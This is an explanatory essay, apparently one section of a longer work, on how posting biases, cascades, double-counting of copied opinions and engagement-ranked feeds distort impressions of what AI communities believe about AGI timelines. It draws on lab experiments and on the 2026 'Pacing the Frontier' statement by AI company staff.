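Some forums draw their posts from many people rather than a few prolific accounts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum about the chatbot, covers posts by 89,346 people, who wrote an average of 1.53 each. Only 32 of them posted more than 50 times, and about half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time. Selective responding can still be strong on a forum like this, because people have more reason to post when the chatbot has just astonished or infuriated them than when it has worked as usual.

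The mix of people posting can also change while everyone's views stay the same. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compares two national surveys. Between them, posting on Twitter/X swung nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans. Across platforms, casual users were drifting away while the most partisan ones kept posting. A user who stayed could easily have mistaken this turnover for many people changing their minds. Likewise, a feed about AI can become more bullish because its sceptics have moved to another site.

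Who follows whom can also make a rare view look common to most people in a network. Suppose three famous accounts expect AGI soon and 1,000 ordinary users don't. Every ordinary user follows the three famous accounts and two ordinary ones, and everybody posts once a day. Each ordinary user then sees three "soon" posts for every two "not soon" posts, although only 3 people in 1,003 expect AGI soon. *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* studies this effect.

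Some posts describe the mood, such as "the vibes have shifted" or "everyone is bearish now". In *What Should We Do With Vibes-Based Analysis?*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell defines vibes as a political elite's theory of public opinion. He thinks such claims usually contain much more information about the elite than about the public. Eric Schmidt's remark about what everyone in San Francisco believes fits this description, since he immediately narrowed "everyone" to everyone he knows.

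### What silence shows

In the example of 10,000 followers, 9,630 post nothing. Of these, 2,700 (28%) expect AGI soon, compared with 30% of the whole group. A reader who knows that a member stayed silent therefore learns almost nothing about that member's view. Assuming that the silent members all agree or all disagree would be a mistake.

Silence is informative when it comes from someone who usually speaks up. Suppose a commentator reviews 90% of the new models that impress him and 30% of those that don't. His silence about the latest one is then seven times as likely if it didn't impress him (a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.1).

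Readers also have trouble telling why people are silent. *Toxic behaviour facilitates echo chamber formation* describes a simulation in which hostility makes people withdraw from a discussion. Many different settings of the simulation matched Twitter data moderately well, and the patterns on Reddit and Gab may have arisen because people who disagreed had left. If researchers with full data sets can't tell whether people were intimidated into silence or had left, someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to.

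### Saying in public what one doubts in private

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view one does not hold in private, because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes people as weighing honesty against how others will treat them, which depends on how many others already take each side. Each person therefore has a threshold, which is how many others must already take their side before they will say what they think.

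Suppose ten members of a forum all say they expect AGI by 2028, but all privately doubt it. One will admit this whatever the others do. Two will speak up once two others have, and the remaining seven are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. The first doubter posts, but nobody joins her because everyone else needs at least two people to go first, so the forum still looks 90% agreed.

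Suppose one of the members who needed to see two public doubters before posting her own doubts takes a job where nobody minds what she posts, and her threshold drops to one. She joins the first doubter, and two is enough for the next person to post. That makes three, and so on until all ten have declared their doubts. Public agreement has fallen from 90% to zero because one person changed jobs, though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

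Unlike Carol in the information cascade, who really did think AGI was slightly more likely than not to be near, the ten forum members don't believe what they post, so their agreement is no guide to their beliefs. When that agreement collapses, they are disclosing opinions they had held for some time, though a reader might assume they had just seen new evidence. Those opinions are still useful evidence if the new posts are honest. Kuran pointed out that they may not be, because once the opposite view dominates, people who sincerely held the old one have a reason to hide it.

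People often misjudge what those around them privately think. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*, which models how people adjust their stated views to their neighbors', describes a study of American opinion on foreign policy. Most Americans preferred to work with other countries, but many of them wrongly believed that the majority favored acting alone. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can keep thresholds like those in the forum from being tested.

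The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a related idea, the spiral of silence, in 1974. People who sense that their view is losing ground go quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the view look weaker than it is, and so more people go quiet. In Kuran's account people may profess the opposite of what they think, while in Noelle-Neumann's it is enough that they stop talking.

Many studies have tested her theory, mostly by correlating how much support people think their view has with how willing they are to express it. The effect is real but small. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan pooled 17 studies in 1997 and found a correlation of about 0.05. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski pooled 66 studies in 2018 and found 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 roughly means that 55% of people speak up when they feel supported and 45% when they don't. That is a posting ratio of about 1.2, which would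 make an evenly divided community look split 55–45.

Ordinary reluctance to disagree therefore seems far too weak to produce a posting ratio of ten, and differences in enthusiasm are a likelier cause. But many of these studies asked people what they would do in an imagined conversation, with nothing at stake. The 2018 analysis found a stronger effect when people were talking with family, friends or neighbors, and it could be stronger still for someone whose job or whole social circle depends on one view of AI.

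### Which way the pressure runs on AI

The pressure to voice or withhold a view on AI timelines differs from person to person. An employee who owns shares in his AI company gains if outsiders expect rapid progress, but he may breach confidentiality by explaining why he expects it, and he may annoy his managers by calling their product dangerous. A university researcher who predicts AGI by 2028 risks looking gullible to colleagues who remember earlier AI booms. On a forum devoted to AI safety, predicting long timelines can look complacent. A newsletter writer known for deflating hype may lose subscribers if she admits that a new model impressed her.

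These are inferences from incentives, which are a poor guide to how many people give in to them. What people do when they have something to lose by speaking is better evidence. An act is strong evidence of a private belief if someone without the belief would be unlikely to do it. A post that pleases its author's employer, readers and friends is not strong evidence, even if the author believes it, because someone who didn't might well have written it too.

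### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement on slowing AI down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The number of signatories later passed 1,350, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. People online can easily summarize this as "over a thousand insiders think AGI is near".

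The text they signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is narrower. It contains no date and doesn't mention AGI. The closest it comes to a forecast is a statement that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", followed by a warning that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing this work, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. Somebody who saw a 10% chance of trouble within five years could honestly sign it.

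The comments some signatories added show how much their views vary. Michael Tontchev of Meta expects superhuman AI within three to ten years. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the pace is dangerous yet, but thinks automated research could make it so within a couple of years. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather people plan it than improvise it in a crisis. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, plausible within two years. Wolfe is reporting other people's opinions, so a reader who has already counted those experts would count them twice by adding his comment.

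How hard it was to sign depended on the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and the company endorsed the statement, as did OpenAI, whose chief scientist signed. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Signing was probably harder at Google and Meta, where senior researchers signed but the companies had not endorsed the statement. Swante Scholz of Google had no obvious personal gain from writing, under his own name, that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

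The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. Nearly a quarter of its 1,134 signatories (267) were anonymous, a rare direct sign that staff who agreed strongly enough to sign still felt some pressure.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a tally by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared signatures that evening with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn:

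| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Half of these signatures came from Anthropic, which has about a fifth of the combined staff. Its employees may worry more, or they may have found it easier to sign, and the tally doesn't show which. If nobody signed insincerely, at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff privately wanted the option of slowing down. The true share could be 10% or 95%, because those who didn't sign include people who disagreed, people who hadn't heard about it by the first evening and people who never sign petitions.

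In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes the statement as unmistakable proof that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what follows. "Many" is fair, and several of the comments do express fear. But he also praises the wording for being about as strong as it could be without losing signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted a blunter text, complained about phrases such as "may need". Softening the text in this way attracts more signatures but makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

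Some signatories wanted the list to change what others would say. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once staff at every lab saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The ten forum members had the same problem, and a list that appears with a thousand names spares almost everyone from going first. If most of the staff who hadn't signed had been waiting only for others to sign first, many more might have signed once the list appeared. The count rose by about a fifth, from 1,134 to a little over 1,350, which suggests that fear of standing alone was not the main thing that held them back, though many may have moved on to other news.

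The statement is decent evidence that people who see unreleased models take the automation of AI research seriously, but weak evidence about the year it might happen. Signatures from colleagues who have seen the same models aren't independent reports.

### Writers who drift toward their followers

Audience capture is a slower process, in which a writer's stated views drift toward what followers reward. Suppose a writer thinks the chance of AGI by 2030 is 50% and has 1,000 followers, split evenly between "soon" and "not soon". One of his more excited posts happens to spread and brings him 500 new followers who all expect AGI soon. If a tenth of the followers who agree with a post like it, his next "soon" post gets 100 likes and his next "not soon" post gets 50. If he then writes more of what gets likes, he attracts still more followers of the same kind. If a sceptical post had spread instead,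 he would have drifted the other way, so his eventual confidence depends on which post happened to spread and contains no information about AI.

The essayist Gurwinder Bhogal popularized the term in *The Perils of Audience Capture* (2022). His main example is Nicholas Perry, who began on YouTube as a slim vegan violinist, switched to filming himself eating, and gained an enormous amount of weight as viewers demanded bigger meals. Bhogal chose the case because it is vivid, and it can't show how common the process is. In 2024 Perry revealed that he had lost most of the weight while posting old recordings, so by then his audience was rewarding a persona he had dropped offscreen. In the same way, a commentator can keep voicing an opinion for followers after privately abandoning it.

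Larger samples provide better evidence. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people in 2021, and found that users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it afterward. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* covers 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed opponents drew more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with them constructively, while a sample of 856 Americans, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. These studies concern political anger and measure what people post or reward, so they don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

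Money strengthens the incentive. X began paying popular accounts in 2023, and in late 2024 it started to base the payments on engagement from its paying subscribers. A post that gives a confident date for AGI and gets subscribers arguing can therefore earn more than one that gives a careful range of probabilities. Nobody appears to have measured whether these payments, or followers' reactions, have changed what AI commentators predict. Some commentators are clearly aware of how their followers might react. Mowshowitz records that when an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy announced that she had signed "Pacing the Frontier", she acknowledged that it wouldn't sit well with her "accelerationist followers". Because she signed despite this, her signature is more informative than one from someone whose followers would have approved.

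### What ranking adds

Platforms usually choose which posts to show by predicting what will hold a user's attention. Take the earlier case of 100 independent writers who split 60 to 40 in favor of "near", which gave a ratio of about 3,300. Suppose people linger on posts they agree with, so the platform shows each user the ten posts that best match her existing view.

A reader who starts at 80% sees ten "near" posts. If she takes them for a random sample, she multiplies her odds by 58 and ends up at 99.6%. A reader who starts at 20% sees ten "far" posts and, making the same assumption, ends up at 0.4%. The crowd as a whole had strong evidence, but neither reader received it. A reader who understood the ranking would know that she would see ten agreeing posts whatever the truth, so she would not change her estimate.

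*Feed for good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) models a platform that maximizes engagement among users who learn from one another. The platform's algorithm relies so heavily on similarities between users that it locks them into echo chambers, and their learning falls toward zero as the platform grows. A bigger platform can find closer matches for each user, and people learn little from someone whose view is nearly the same as their own. The wisdom of crowds depends on many people who differ, but in this model the ranking mostly shows users people like themselves.

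Understanding how a platform selects content gives users only limited protection. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) models a perfectly rational user who ends up no better off than if she had received no information, and with more extreme beliefs than if she had chosen her own reading. Roughly, the platform gives her only enough information to make it worthwhile to keep looking. *Learning from Viral Information* (2022) examines feeds that promote widely shared stories. A false story that becomes popular early is shown more and therefore shared more, and it can keep shaping beliefs even when most later information contradicts it. This can happen whether users are rational or naive.

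All three models isolate one motive. Real platforms also show users posts from accounts they follow, and some offer a chronological feed, so experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

### Correcting for a filter

A filter is anything that makes one view more likely than another to reach the reader, and its ratio is how many times more likely. A reader who roughly knows the ratio can undo the filter by dividing the odds she sees by it. In the first example, the odds among posts were 30 to 7, and dividing by ten gives 3 to 7, or 30%. When filters act one after another, their ratios multiply. If people who expect AGI soon are three times as likely to post and the ranking is twice as likely to show their posts, the combined ratio is six.

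| Share of posts that are "soon" | No filter | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 33% | 13% | 5% |
| 81% | 81% | 59% | 30% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 66% | 39% |

The entries are the shares of members who actually expect AGI soon. They are so sensitive to the ratio that even 95% agreement could come from a community where most members disagree.

Each rare post also represents more people than a common one. At a ratio of ten, each "soon" post in the example represents 10 followers and each "not soon" post represents 100. A reader who dismisses the few dissenters as cranks is therefore ignoring the posts that each represent the most people.

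Changes over time are easier to interpret than levels if the filter stays the same. If the share of "soon" posts rises from 81% to 90%, the odds among posts roughly double. At any fixed ratio, the odds among members also roughly double. At a ratio of ten, for example, the share of members who expect AGI soon rises from 30% to about 47%. But filters change, as the swing in who posts on X shows, and a new ranking algorithm or a rival site can change one within weeks.

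Usually the reader has no idea what the ratio is, and her uncertainty limits how much she can learn from the feed. Let q be the probability that filters alone would make the feed look this one-sided even if AGI were far off. The probability of seeing such a feed is then at least q if AGI is far off and at most 1 if AGI is near, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/q.

| Chance that filters alone would produce the feed (q) | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest estimate for a reader who starts at 20% |
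|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 5% | 20 | 83% |

This limit doesn't depend on the number of posts. A hundred independent writers who split 60 to 40 would justify a ratio of 3,300 if she knew she was seeing all of them. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that the feed would look the same regardless, they can justify a ratio of at most 5. The limit applies equally to someone whose feed contains only writers who think AGI is decades away.

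She can raise it only by learning about the filter, which means hearing from people whose views it hides. If she picked 50 of the 10,000 followers at random and asked each one privately, about 15 would expect AGI soon, and the number would fall between 9 and 21 about 95% of the time. From those answers she would learn that "soon" is a minority view, which she could not tell from the 370 posts. She would need nearly all 50 to reply, though, because if only the enthusiasts answered, the poll would have the same fault as the feed.

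## Experiments on copying, votes and ranked feeds

Ann, Bob and Carol reason exactly as the cascade model requires. Experiments can show whether real people do. None of the main experiments concerns AI timelines; participants guessed which urn a ball came from, estimated calories, chose songs or scrolled through political posts. How much a reader can learn about her feed from these experiments depends on what the two have in common.

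### Following the person in front

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested information cascades in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, the other held two dark and one light, and a die roll decided which urn was used. Six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing a guess about the urn, so later participants heard the earlier guesses but never saw the balls. A correct guess earned $2. The ball's color matches the urn's majority color two times in three, which gives each draw a likelihood ratio of 2, somewhat stronger than the 1.5 that Ann, Bob and Carol had.

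If the first two guesses match, everyone afterward should ignore their own ball. Guesses favored one urn strongly enough for this to apply in 56 rounds, and a cascade formed in 41 of those rounds. If people reason as the model says, about one in five such cascades settles on the wrong urn.

When other economists ran the experiment with lines of 20 and 40 people instead of six, cascades kept collapsing and re-forming because someone would occasionally trust their own ball over the earlier guesses. When a line switched sides, it went from the wrong answer to the right one more often than not.

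This stubbornness is common. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and looked at the situations in which people would have earned more by following others against their own evidence. Most of the time, they stuck with their own evidence. The average player gave up on it only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1, although anything worse than even odds should have been enough.

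Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment published under the same title, argued that this overstates the problem. Weizsäcker had judged whether following others was the better choice by how often it turned out to be right in the data, and in a small experiment a lucky run of balls can distort that frequency. The players knew what was in the urns, so they could ignore such luck and wrongly look biased. Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues redid the analysis with the true contents of the urns, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in the original paper. They needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before they would follow others, and they collected 87% of what perfect choices would have earned them. In a single large experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found almost no reluctance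 to follow others.

Even the smaller bias would make a feed more informative. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all follow their own evidence unless the odds against it exceed 1.6 to 1. Two "near" posts no longer make Carol ignore her contrary evidence, because that evidence brings the odds down to 1.5 to 1. A cascade now starts only when one answer leads by three posts, and it settles on the right answer 77% of the time instead of 63%. A hundred "near" posts then have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 instead of 1.7, which would move our reader from 20% to 46% instead of 30%.

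Everybody in these experiments had a ball, however, and many members of an online crowd have none.

### Counting one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested the opposite mistake. Their participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent guess that was right on average. One group saw all four guesses. The other saw A's guess and three messages, each of which averaged A's guess with the guess of one other computer. In one of the ten tasks, the numbers were these:

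| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guesses | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Guesses blended with A's | 12 | 10.5 | 11 | 6 | 9.88 |

Both groups had the same information. Anyone who knows that A guessed 12 and that the average of A and B is 10.5 can work out that B guessed 9. Before starting, participants had to answer questions showing that they understood how the messages were produced. Even so, the median answer in this task was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks, the second group's answers were significantly biased toward A's guess. This cost them almost half of what participants typically earned beyond the show-up fee, and tripling the stakes didn't help.

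The average obscures the fact that most people either untangled the messages fully or averaged them as if they were four separate opinions, with few in between. Those who went wrong seem not to have noticed the problem. They weren't being lazy, since they spent about as long on the instructions as the others. The error essentially disappeared with only two computers and one blended message, but it came back with more messages, even when the arithmetic was no harder. When Enke and Zimmermann showed people both versions, the vast majority got the blended one right.

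Repetition is much harder to notice in a feed than in a laboratory. A feed can hold forty messages, while the experiment had four, and it comes with no diagram of who has been reading whom. But if the main obstacle is noticing the repetition, a reader may gain a lot just by asking which original sources her forty posts go back to.

In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) studied what happens when people copy others who are themselves copying. Each player had a private whole number, positive or negative, and could see what earlier players had entered. Players tried to enter the sum of their own number and all earlier players' private numbers. When they moved one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the last entry, which already included all the earlier numbers. About 75% did so. Players earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71%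 they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

In a second version, four people moved at once in each round. Suppose the first four hold 1, 2, −1 and 3. They enter those numbers, which add up to 5. The next four hold 1, 0, 2 and −1. Each adds 5 to their own number, so they enter 6, 5, 7 and 4, for a total of 22. A player in the third round needs the sum of all eight original numbers, which is 7. To work it out from the screen, she has to realize that the 22 includes the first round's 5 four times, and subtract 5 three times. If she just adds up every entry she can see, she gets 27.

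About 35% of players made this kind of subtraction in the third round, and far fewer did later, when the sums became more complicated. Most games ended with entries about ten times too extreme. On average, players would have earned more by ignoring everyone else. Given how the others were playing, they would have done best to shrink what they inferred from earlier entries by 98%.

Forty people who read the same posts in the morning and post their reactions to a model release that evening resemble the second version much more than the first. Eyster and his colleagues are cautious about applying their experiment to real life. People may be better at spotting repetition in opinions than in sums, but the experiment may also have made the problem unusually easy to see, in which case people would do worse outside it.

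### How people can trust others too little and too much

People in the urn experiments gave too little weight to others, while people in the other two gave them too much. Both can be true because the experiments measured different things. The urn experiments tested how people weigh their own evidence against other people's choices. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment tested whether people notice when some messages repeat the same information.

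The same reader can underreact to a few independent posts and overreact to many copied ones. Suppose she counts every two posts as one. When she sees two independent posts, each with a ratio of 1.5, she uses a combined ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.25 and stays too close to her own view. When she later sees forty accounts repeat a single forecast, she counts them as twenty separate opinions and arrives at a ratio of about 3,300 instead of 1.5. Eyster and his colleagues cite a finding by March and Ziegelmeyer that fits this pattern. Players with very precise private information tended to lose out when a large enough crowd of less informed players contradicted them.

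The usual urn experiment can't reveal the second mistake, because players name an urn without showing how sure they are. Copying is also nearly always the right choice when all the earlier players agree, whether a player reasons carefully or just counts their choices.

Economists still disagree about how widespread overcounting is. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021), participants took turns stating their beliefs about the value of a good, each seeing all the earlier statements. The results matched a model of people who trust their own evidence too much, rather than one of people who count the same information twice. But these participants also spoke one at a time, which leaves little overlapping information to sort out, and the large errors elsewhere appeared when several people spoke at once.

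### Estimates that drift together

In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Switzerland for numerical facts, such as the length of the country's border with Italy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw nothing. With this information, students gave more similar answers, but the group's average came no closer to the truth. As the range narrowed, the truth more often fell at its edge. The students also grew more confident, so anyone who looked only at the last round would have seen a confident group in close agreement, though it was no more accurate than before. The researchers warned that even mild influence can do damage (Bownds 2011, reprinting their summary).

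*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this drift to select answers, keeping those of people who barely move after seeing everyone else's. These subgroups were often far more accurate than the whole group, whereas selecting the people who declared the most confidence didn't help. A reader could try something similar by looking for forecasters whose dates stayed the same while general opinion shifted. The comparison is imperfect because the length of a border doesn't change between rounds, while AI does. A forecaster whose date never moves may know something, or may be ignoring new developments.

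Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result. They recruited 1,360 people online for an "Intelligence Game", in which groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. Everyone gave a first answer alone and then had chances to revise it. In some groups, each member saw the answers of the same number of other members. In others, one member was central and the rest saw only that member's answers. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

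The evenly connected groups became more accurate on average, because people who were far off tended to revise more than people who were close. If the true figure is 100 and two people guess 105 and 155, their average is 130. If the first then moves a tenth of the way toward that average and the second moves half the way, they end at 107.5 and 142.5, and the new average is 125. If both had moved by the same proportion, the average would have stayed at 130. In the groups with a central figure, the average moved toward that person's guess, which improved accuracy only when it pulled the average toward the truth. Overall, these groups lost accuracy.

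A feed centered on two or three famous forecasters is closer to the second arrangement. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks, and found that whether a forum of equals does better depends on the first guesses. When the first guesses formed a roughly symmetrical bell shape, groups did better with evenly spread influence. When most guesses were low and a few were enormous, groups did better if some members had more influence than others.

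To see why, suppose nine people's guesses average 8 and a tenth person guesses 300. The plain average is about 37, far from what nearly all of them think. If one person picked at random strongly influences the group, nine times out of ten that person will be one of the nine, and the group's answer will end up closer to 8.

Guesses about the number of years until AGI probably have this lopsided shape, since they can't go below zero and have no upper limit. But in Almaatouq's model anyone is equally likely to be at the center, whereas people online get there by attracting followers, so this doesn't make famous forecasters a good guide. A reader can also limit the effect of wild guesses by taking the median, which doesn't require a central figure.

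Results also vary widely by subject. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* describes an experiment with 1,000 questions on 50 topics and more than 500,000 answers. The crowd's answer beat the typical member's overall, but not on every question. In some cases, people who could see the crowd's current answer herded toward it and made the crowd's answer worse.

Participants in most of these experiments exchanged only numbers, whereas people online also give reasons. Reasons should help because readers can check them, but Almaatouq and his colleagues treat open discussion as another way of giving some people more influence, since talkative and persuasive members sway the rest. Whether that helps again depends on the first guesses. The experimenters also knew the right answers, so they could check which groups had become more accurate. Nobody can do that yet for the arrival of AGI, so members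 of an AI forum can shift their estimates together for years without learning whether they have become more accurate.

### One upvote and eight sets of charts

In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a website where users shared news and voted each other's comments up or down. Over five months, they gave one upvote to 4,049 randomly chosen new comments and one downvote to 1,942, and left the rest of the 101,281 comments alone. The first person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one, and the artificially upvoted comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users made up for them with extra upvotes.

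A score of 10 instead of 8 isn't enough to make a fringe view look like the consensus. The effect also varied by topic, appearing for comments on politics, culture and business but not on economics or IT. A thread about AI timelines could easily belong to either group. However, the site didn't sort comments by score. On Reddit or LessWrong, an early vote also moves a comment up the page, where more people read it and vote on it.

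Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had already shown how much that matters in a 2006 paper. They set up a music site with 48 songs by little-known bands and sent 14,341 visitors to different copies of it. Visitors to one copy saw only the songs, while visitors to eight others also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same copy had downloaded each song. All the copies started with zero downloads, the same songs and the same kind of audience, so any difference in which songs became hits was due to luck.

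The eight copies produced different hits. "Lockdown", a song by the band 52metro, came 26th in the copy without download counts, but first in one of the eight others and 40th in another. In a second run, the researchers sorted the songs by downloads instead of scattering them over the page. This widened the gap between hits and flops and made hits even harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but nearly anything could happen to the ones in between.

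If a reader of an AI feed had eight copies of her community, with the same models, benchmarks and people, she could see which opinions became popular in all eight and which in only one or two. She has one copy, so she should expect that some of its favorite arguments are popular because of who posted first. Salganik and Watts later reversed the song rankings by showing visitors false counts that put the least popular songs on top. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, which gives some hope that very good arguments can recover from a bad start in a forum.

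Songs are easier to judge than forecasts, though. A listener needs three minutes to find out whether she likes one.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Most recent experiments on ranked feeds concern American politics. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Participants rated the ranked posts as more partisan, by 0.24 standard deviations, and angrier, by 0.47. The average ranked post was therefore angrier than about two-thirds of the chronological posts. Among political posts alone, the gap in anger was 0.75, yet users did not prefer the political posts the ranking had picked. Ranking by what users said they wanted to see made the feed less angry, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with, which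 would make the feed less useful to someone testing her own estimate.

A feed's ranking can change what people see without changing what they think. In a 2023 paper, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election, switching some users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party barely changed.

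Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) suspected that such experiments changed the wrong thing, since a chronological feed can also contain many hostile posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This shifted people's feelings about the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. A longer experiment around the same election gave 9,386 desktop users on three platforms either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months. The alternatives reduced polarization by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

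Many people formed their views on AI timelines in the past few years, so those views may be easier to change than feelings about a political party, which have usually had decades to become fixed. No experiment has settled this.

William Brady, whose earlier work showed that likes encourage people to express outrage, led the newest of these studies, published in *Nature* in 2026. It also comes closest to the reader's problem, because his team asked people what they thought others in their network believed. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the team randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, as the big platforms do, and one was chronological. The third gave less prominence to the extreme accounts that engagement ranking usually favors,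 without assessing what any post said.

After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much members of their own network disliked the other party. Few participants had interacted with the heated posts. A small group of accounts wrote most of these posts and supplied most of the reactions, and the ranking spread the posts to everyone else.

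A reader deciding how far to trust her community has to start from her impression of what its members think, and the engagement feed distorted this kind of impression. Participants with that feed saw more toxic posts but concluded that their network tolerated toxicity less than it really did. Brady guesses that they also saw the angry replies and took these as the majority's view. The reader therefore can't reliably correct for the distortion by assuming that a ranked feed exaggerates whatever is loudest. In an AI feed, mocking replies to a forecast of AGI in 2027 could make short timelines look rarer than they are, while approving replies could make them look more common.

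Brady's third feed reduced the divisive material, and people said they enjoyed it more than the engagement feed. Few platforms offer anything like it, but a reader whose app has a chronological option can roughly repeat his comparison by counting the "soon" and "not soon" posts among the first hundred in each feed. If the split is 90 to 10 in the ranked feed and 70 to 30 in the chronological one, the ranking raises the odds of "soon" from 2.3 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of nearly four. She would still have to correct for who chooses to post, which affects both feeds.

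## Surveys inside AI communities: who defers to whom, and who is counted

One way to find out whether forty people got their AI timelines from the same source is to ask them. Hardly anyone has done this. The best attempt took place on the EA Forum and LessWrong in October 2022.

### The same ten people

Sam Clarke observed in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that it had become fashionable to ask people about their timelines and to have an answer ready. Clarke suspected that few people had worked out their own answer, and that the rest were deferring, or adopting someone else's estimate because of who held it, and rarely mentioned it. People might then be treating each other's dates as separate opinions when all the dates came from perhaps ten people, a number Clarke used only as an illustration. Clarke had no data at that point.

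Clarke worried that people would become too sure of their dates for AGI, that the community would think it had settled a question it had barely studied, and that circles of friends might converge on similar dates for no good reason. Clarke didn't think this convergence was always bad, because somebody should be doing serious work on each of several assumptions about when AGI will come.

Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on Clarke's post, described a case from 2018 in which more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some threshold (he has forgotten which). When he asked why they thought so, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people, and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and it happened about a year later. The claim was worth taking seriously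 because Hassabis presumably knew what his own laboratory was close to doing, but the people repeating it should have been counted as one source rather than a dozen.

Another commenter, Emrik, pointed out that people can also defer without realizing it. When someone gives an AI timeline and technical reasons for it, a listener may think the reasons persuaded her when she is really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also leave out the counterarguments. Clarke admitted to having made the listener's mistake many times.

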